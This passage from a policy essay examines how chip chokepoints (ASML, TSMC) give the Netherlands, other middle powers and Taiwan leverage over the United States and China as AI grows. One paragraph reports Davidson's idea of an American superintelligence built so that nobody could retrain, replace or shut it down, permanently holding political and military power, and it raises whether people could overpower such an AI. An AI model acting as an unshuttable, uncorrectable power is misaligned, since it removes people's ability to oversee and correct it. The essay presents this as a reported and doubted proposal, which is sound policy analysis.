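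The project would still have to buy its chips from Nvidia, and Washington could block the sale. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the members threaten to restrict EUV machines and other supplies if the United States stops the chips. He thinks chokepoints are of limited use in normal conditions, but that this threat would be more credible than one from the Netherlands alone. Several countries would make it together, it would also frighten Nvidia, and they would demand only that existing sales continue. Washington might also think it would lose little by selling chips to a European project it expected to fail.

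That calculation would change if the project did well. Washington would then lose more by complying, and it could offer any single member a private deal to leave. Leicht proposes that members commit their money irrevocably in advance. He still doesn't expect the project to happen, because finance ministries will not borrow $500 billion for a speculative technology.

He argues that cheaper versions would achieve little. A developer that stays a few months behind the leaders helps little if the leaders stop releasing their best models, because it can no longer see or copy them. If the best models remain available, he argues, a country can buy them. That argument overlooks the value of having a fallback ready in case Washington later cuts off access. The blogger guywj praises the essay in *The Future's Not Set* but warns that it risks becoming a case for doing nothing.

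### Davidson's plan for binding the United States

In a post for Forethought, Tom Davidson, a researcher there, suggests how allies could make lasting bargains with the United States. He considers a more extreme future, in which American companies build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and the United States might eventually produce 99 per cent of the world's output. A bargain that an ally makes today would be worth little if America could then ignore it.

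**Access in exchange for chips.** Under this bargain, allies keep supplying the United States with chips and chipmaking machines, and support it diplomatically against China. In return, they get frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They also host data centres and invest in AI companies, so that cutting them off becomes expensive. Access might be enough to keep them prosperous, because AI creates value only in combination with factories, skilled workers and established businesses, most of which are outside the United States. Competition between AI companies might also keep model prices low.

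**A credible option to turn to China.** If America refused access, allies would threaten to sell chips and machines to China instead. If they followed through, the United States would lose supplies and its main rival would gain them. Davidson concedes that the idea is far outside what politicians would consider today. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which have the most to sell, are also badly placed to make the threat because they rely on American military support, in Taiwan's case against China itself. China would also be an unreliable partner, as its export controls on Japan show. And ASML could not serve Chinese customers for long if the United States stopped sending it parts.

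Because the United States may no longer need its allies' chips once it has superintelligence, Davidson suggests that allies demand a way to destroy American data centres if Washington withdraws access. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project and expects governments to consider it only once they understand how much is at stake. The switch would give America a reason to keep the agreement, but America would have to accept it while it still needed its allies, and could look for ways to disable it afterwards. It could also keep copies of its models elsewhere. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* criticises another plan that threatened an ally's digital infrastructure, arguing that it left no way to back down and gave every member strong reasons to defect.

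As a last resort, allies would insist that American superintelligence refuse to attack them or interfere in their politics. America could still become as rich as it liked, but Davidson admits that the restriction would bind America only if nobody could retrain the AI, replace it or shut it down. The United States would have to hand over political and military power to the AI permanently, which he says it might consider insane. Outsiders would also struggle to verify the restriction, because they would need to know whether people and other AI systems together could ever overpower the AI. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. He thinks a gradual transfer of control, with no clear moment when people lose it, is more realistic.

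Davidson also gives reasons against a world with many strong states, such as a greater risk of war and more pressure to race towards dangerous technology. His plan would require middle powers to take superintelligence seriously, which he notes could speed up its arrival.

### Why leverage may have to be used early

In January 2025 Leicht advised middle powers to negotiate as soon as possible because the terms would get worse as AI grew. An episode of the High Variance podcast suggests they may have only a few years to do so. In June 2026 Leicht told 80,000 Hours that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the cost of the allied model, because chips would be scarcer and Washington more alert. Davidson likewise expects American allies to have less influence the further America pulls ahead.

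This is not obvious for ASML, since better AI should increase demand for its machines, and a replacement would probably take years to build even with AI's help. But the holder's own growing dependence on American models could shorten the window. In the illustrative table below, a country threatens to withhold its machines, and the United States would respond by cutting off access to American models. Losses are per year, and the country's loss from the cutoff uses the earlier calculation, with AI work worth $10 billion a year today and $200 billion later.

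| | Today | AI widely used, fallback does 50% of the work | AI widely used, fallback does 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| American loss without the machines | $50 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Country's lost sales | $20 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Country's loss without American models | $1 billion | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| American loss for each dollar the country loses | $2.40 | $1.40 | $3.30 |

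The machines become four times as valuable to America, but the country's position improves only if it has a good substitute for American models, and worsens if it has a poor one. A middle power that wants to bargain later therefore needs a good fallback as much as it needs its chokepoint, and it can prepare one without threatening anyone.

A country that holds a chokepoint gets better terms by bargaining early, but it has to rely on the other side to keep them after its own leverage has gone. Hosting a data centre helps, because Washington would lose working computing power if it broke the deal. Davidson's switches and self-restraining AI are meant to solve the same problem if data centres abroad no longer matter.

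A threat also has drawbacks for the country that makes it. Carrying it out would deprive ASML of its best customers, and even a successful threat would push the United States to look for another supplier. American officials worried that their own foreign direct product rule would have the same effect. Leicht acknowledges that if the allies used their chokepoints to protect a joint AI project, they could not also use them to secure access to American models.

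The Netherlands can benefit from ASML without taking these risks. Dylan expects the company to become a key bottleneck as demand for computing power grows, and to be able to earn much higher margins. The Dutch government can tax those profits whether or not it influences US policy.

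## How AI changes the protection that chipmaking gives Taiwan

ASML brings the Netherlands money and a little influence, but many people in Taiwan hope that TSMC will prevent a war. China claims the self-governing island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has not promised to fight for it. Taiwan dominates leading-edge chip production and, according to ORF's *The Global Microchip Conflict*, earns over 60 per cent of the world's foundry revenue. The idea that its position in chipmaking protects Taiwan from attack is called the silicon shield.

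The idea that chipmaking protects Taiwan combines two claims, that China will not attack because it would lose chips it needs, and that the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs the chips too. If China learned to do without Taiwan's chips while American AI companies kept relying on them, only the second claim would still hold.

More capable AI seems to strengthen the protection that chipmaking gives Taiwan, because each accelerator does more valuable work and a war that stopped production would hurt both the United States and China more. But as the United States depends more on Taiwan, China could also do more harm to its main rival by stopping the factories.

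### When dependence invites an attack

Suppose China's leaders count their own loss of chips as a reason not to attack, and the American loss as a partial reason to attack. Let r be the value they put on each dollar that the United States loses. The protection that chips give Taiwan is then:

protection = China's loss − r × American loss

The figures in the table are illustrative, in billions of dollars, and r is 0.25.

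| Case | China's loss | American loss | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 400 | 300 |
| AI makes the chips five times as valuable to both | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| The same, but China makes most of its own AI chips | 400 | 2,000 | −100 |
| The same, and half of American supply has left Taiwan | 400 | 1,000 | 150 |

In the third case, the factories give China a small reason to attack, but the calculation leaves out the American response. Compared with the starting point, the larger American loss is worth an extra $400 billion to China. If a war with the United States would cost China $10 trillion, a rise of 4 percentage points in the probability of American intervention would cancel that gain. American dependence therefore protects Taiwan if it raises that probability by more than 4 points.

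A blockade might avoid an American military response. Taiwan imports over 95 per cent of its energy, so China could stop Taiwan's chip factories by turning back fuel tankers, and an American president might hesitate to fire the first shot.

An attack that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would not quickly give China more AI computing power than the United States. The United States has about seven times as much as China, and the chips already in its data centres would keep running. If Huawei doubled its output every year, from less than 1 per cent of what its American competitors produce, and the United States got no new chips, China would still need more than five years to match today's American total. The American total would shrink as old chips wore out, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that AI chips typically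 last only a few years. But the United States would have factories in Arizona by then.

Stopping Taiwan's chip factories therefore makes more sense as an attempt to keep a rival from pulling further ahead. A state could sabotage data centres for the same reason. Stopping the factories would work badly if AI were already improving its own software quickly, because the United States could keep making progress with the chips it already had.

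AI chip production is concentrated in a few plants, which makes it a small target. Most AI chips in 2025 came from versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that only two or three plants could run that process. Newer accelerators use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which the company also runs at only a few sites.

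### The network behind TSMC

In *The Chain of Peace*, the political scientists Pham and Scholten (2026) think the usual account of the silicon shield is wrong about the mechanism. If TSMC could make leading-edge chips using only Taiwanese inputs, they argue, China would have a strong reason to invade, because it could capture the factories and run them. Japan seized oil fields in South-East Asia during the Second World War for this reason. But a captured chip factory would still need ASML's machines, Zeiss's mirrors, American design software and Japanese chemicals, and the countries that supply them would stop doing so.

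Pham and Scholten call this arrangement the silicon testudo, after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that nobody could control the company by force, and Pham and Scholten think he was referring to the supply network, not armed resistance.

*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), a study in the *Review of International Political Economy*, considers the foreign inputs inside traded goods as well as the amount of trade, an idea introduced in a 2023 conference paper with the same title. It applies qualitative comparative analysis to all international crises. This method treats each crisis as a combination of conditions, such as heavy trade with or without foreign inputs, and looks for combinations that consistently go with escalation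 or with peace. A case study of chips then traces the mechanism through relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington.

Pham and Scholten conclude that global value chains, in which many countries contribute to one product, on the whole make war less likely. Their method can show that a pattern is consistent, but it does not estimate how much a chokepoint reduces the probability of war. Their sample also contains few close parallels, since no other product has depended on a network quite like the one behind leading-edge chips. Other possible causes of peace across the Taiwan Strait include American military power and the difficulty of landing an army on the island.

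Statistical evidence on ordinary trade supports the same conclusion. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* uses data on pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014. Countries that trade more may fight less simply because they already get on well, so the study looks at changes in trade caused by air transport improving relative to shipping. These improvements helped some pairs more than others for reasons that had little to do with politics. It finds that more trade made conflict both less likely and less intense. But this is an average over many products and countries, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its large energy trade with Europe.

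The testudo argument is convincing about an attacker who wants to use the factories, but much weaker about one who wants to deny them to others, because the fragility of the network then helps the attacker. A government that only wanted to slow American AI would not care that the captured machines had stopped working. Pham and Scholten believe their mechanism also applies to blockades and other pressure short of war if Western governments make clear what would trigger retaliation, though they accept that it works best against a full invasion.

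AI might also help an occupier run captured factories, because a system trained on TSMC's production records could replace some of the engineers who had fled or refused to work. The system could not make replacement parts for ASML's light source, so production of the most advanced chips would probably still stop before long.

A deterrent also works only if its targets know about it. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes a tabletop exercise, in which players act out decisions in a crisis. Most participants did not know how interdependent the chip supply chain was or how much time and money an alternative would take, and none understood well the vulnerabilities created by Taiwan's dominance. China's leaders have probably learned more since then from their experience of American export controls.

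### Whether export controls weaken the shield

Dale Copeland, a political scientist whose theory Pham and Scholten draw on, argues that dependence on trade discourages war only while leaders expect the trade to continue. If they expect it to end anyway, they have less to lose by going to war. The United States already stops TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers, so China no longer risks losing those chips by attacking Taiwan.

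Pham and Scholten think that broad export controls undermine deterrence by pushing China to replace the whole chip supply network. They want narrow controls on technology with direct military uses, with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. In 2023 the Hoover Institution had treated China's dependence on American and allied chip technology as a possible means of deterring military action. The threat to cut off this technology works only while China still receives it, and each new control leaves less to cut off.

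Supporters of the controls reply that China would have sought independence anyway. Pham and Scholten concede that their recommendation assumes the risk of war is spread fairly evenly over the short and long term. Analysts who expect the danger to peak soon might reasonably prefer a technological lead now, and short AI timelines strengthen that case. But controls that leave China far behind just as AI becomes decisive would give it more reason to stop Taiwan's chip factories.

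### The American stake in Taiwan

On 18 September 2026 Sherry Hsiao argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that AI has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI industry, and its leaders would want the island even if it had no chip factories. American companies need more from Taiwan each year. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply-chain partners there, AMD's competing Helios system also relies on Taiwanese companies, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make Jalapeño, its first custom chip. Hsiao wants Washington to use this dependence to make a business case for stability in the Taiwan Strait, both to Americans and to Beijing.

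That case may be more persuasive to Americans than to Beijing. If Taiwan matters to the United States mainly as the source of its lead in AI, Chinese officials could conclude that stability in the strait favours the Americans.

In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026), Lyle Goldstein says he thinks dependence on Taiwan's chips could draw the United States into a disastrous war. He opposes fighting a nuclear-armed China near its own coast over interests that matter little to most Americans. He worries that even TSMC's investment in Arizona could work like a large bribe by giving Washington an economic interest in protecting Taiwan. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours American military restraint and with which Goldstein is associated, argues in *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) that a great-power war would do far more damage than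 losing the chips. It warns that military build-ups could provoke the attack they are meant to prevent, and recommends easing tensions to allow time to find other suppliers.

For today's chip industry, it is hard to dispute that a war over Taiwan would do more harm than losing access to its chips, since a war could kill very large numbers of people and destroy the factories too. AI could narrow the difference if a government believed that losing Taiwan meant losing control of transformative AI to China. But fighting would not necessarily save the factories, which are fragile and within range of Chinese missiles. The value of the chips is therefore a better reason to prevent a war than to fight one.

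Goldstein fears that investment in the Arizona chip plants ties the United States and Taiwan together, while Pham and Scholten warn that a United States able to make all its own chips would be less willing to defend Taiwan. Both could be right at different times. While the Arizona plants still need engineers, parts and packaging from Taiwan, each new plant adds to what Americans would lose in a war, but they would lose less once the plants can run without that support.

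### What has left Taiwan

TSMC's plans for Arizona have grown quickly. By 2023 the company had tripled its planned investment to $40 billion and added a second factory, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. In March 2025 it raised the total to $165 billion. Goldstein cites a New York Times opinion article from October 2026 that gives the total as about $250 billion for ten plants. Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that the new plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition is decided, citing shortages of labour and water. The first Arizona factory supports her view, since it began volume production more than four years after TSMC announced it.

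The table shows the position as TSMC and its partners described it up to early 2026.

| Stage | In Taiwan | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2-nanometre chips | Mass production since late 2025 | Third Arizona factory, due around the end of the decade |
| 3-nanometre chips | Mass production since late 2022 | Second Arizona factory, due in 2027 |
| 4- and 5-nanometre chips | Mass production since 2020 | First Arizona factory, running since late 2024 |
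| Advanced packaging | Most of the world's capacity for accelerators | Plants due from about 2028 |
| AI servers | Many of the parts, and the companies that assemble most servers | New assembly plants, chiefly in Texas |

TSMC said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually have about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips. Its first factory in Japan makes older kinds of chips, and the one it is building in Germany will too, so neither could replace the supply of accelerators.

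Packaging limits how much the Arizona factories help. The first Arizona-made wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for TSMC to join the processors to their memory. If Arizona made half of America's AI chips but Taiwan packaged all of them, a blockade would cut off the whole supply. Taiwan's packaging should be easier to replace than its chipmaking, because Intel and the American company Amkor already package advanced chips, but they would need time to add capacity and qualify each customer's design.

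Server assembly is even easier to move. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron already assemble many servers in Mexico and the United States. The companies themselves would be harder to replace because they coordinate hundreds of suppliers, many of them in Taiwan.

### Taiwan's rules on its best technology

Taiwan's government has reason to keep TSMC's newest technology at home, but refusing to let the company expand abroad would anger the United States, the ally it most needs. For years it required TSMC's overseas plants to use processes at least one generation behind the newest in Taiwan. In April 2025 the legislature amended the Industrial Innovation Act to give the government firmer power to block overseas investments that threaten national security. Late that year officials described a stricter rule that would keep overseas plants two generations behind.

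TSMC's 5-nanometre and 2-nanometre chips went into mass production about five years apart, so two generations currently take about five years. Arizona's 4-nanometre factory satisfies the stricter rule. The 3-nanometre factory due in 2027 would satisfy it only after Taiwan had started a process newer than 2 nanometres, and whether the factory complies may depend on how officials count generations. If AI shortened the time between generations, Taiwan could let newer technology go abroad sooner without changing the rule.

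The rule keeps the United States dependent on Taiwan for the most efficient chips, but not for all useful ones. If Taiwan's factories stopped, American companies could build accelerators on the older processes available in Arizona, though these chips would use more electricity. The protection Taiwan gets from the newest process therefore depends on how much worse the older chips are for AI. Washington could also press Taiwan to relax the rule. In January 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of moving 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Taiwan's vice-premier soon called impossible.

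Taiwan also restricts what goes to China. In December 2023 its government listed chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below among its core technologies, so its national security law covers theft of that know-how. In June 2025 it began requiring Taiwanese firms to get a licence to export strategic goods to Huawei and SMIC. These measures slow China's efforts to copy TSMC, and by Copeland's reasoning they also reduce what China would lose in a war.

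### What is known about Beijing's intentions

China wanted Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Chinese state media reported that Xi had warned of conflict if Washington mishandled the issue of Taiwan. In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had told his forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to invade. Chips have come up as a motive at least once, in 2022, when Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a state-linked Chinese think tank, said China should seize TSMC if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia. She was not speaking for the government.

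Hsiao's main evidence is a proposal by Chinese regulators to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. She argues that if Xi wanted Taiwan for its factories, he would not be trying to build an AI industry that doesn't use them. This is a good argument against the idea that China would invade to capture TSMC.

The proposal does not show that the shield still works, because a government would also want to reduce its dependence on Taiwan if it had already decided to attack, or if it were only protecting itself against American export controls. Washington mostly allows China to buy Taiwan's older chips, so if Beijing tried to replace those too, export controls would be a less likely explanation. But Beijing might also do that simply to support Chinese chipmakers.

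No public evidence shows that Chinese leaders have considered stopping Taiwan's chip factories to slow American AI. That idea comes from reasoning about incentives, as does the belief that fear of losing chips has restrained them so far. Taiwan's government and the United States can prepare for a shutdown by moving packaging and storing spare chips outside Taiwan, but they would be unwise to rely on that fear to restrain China.
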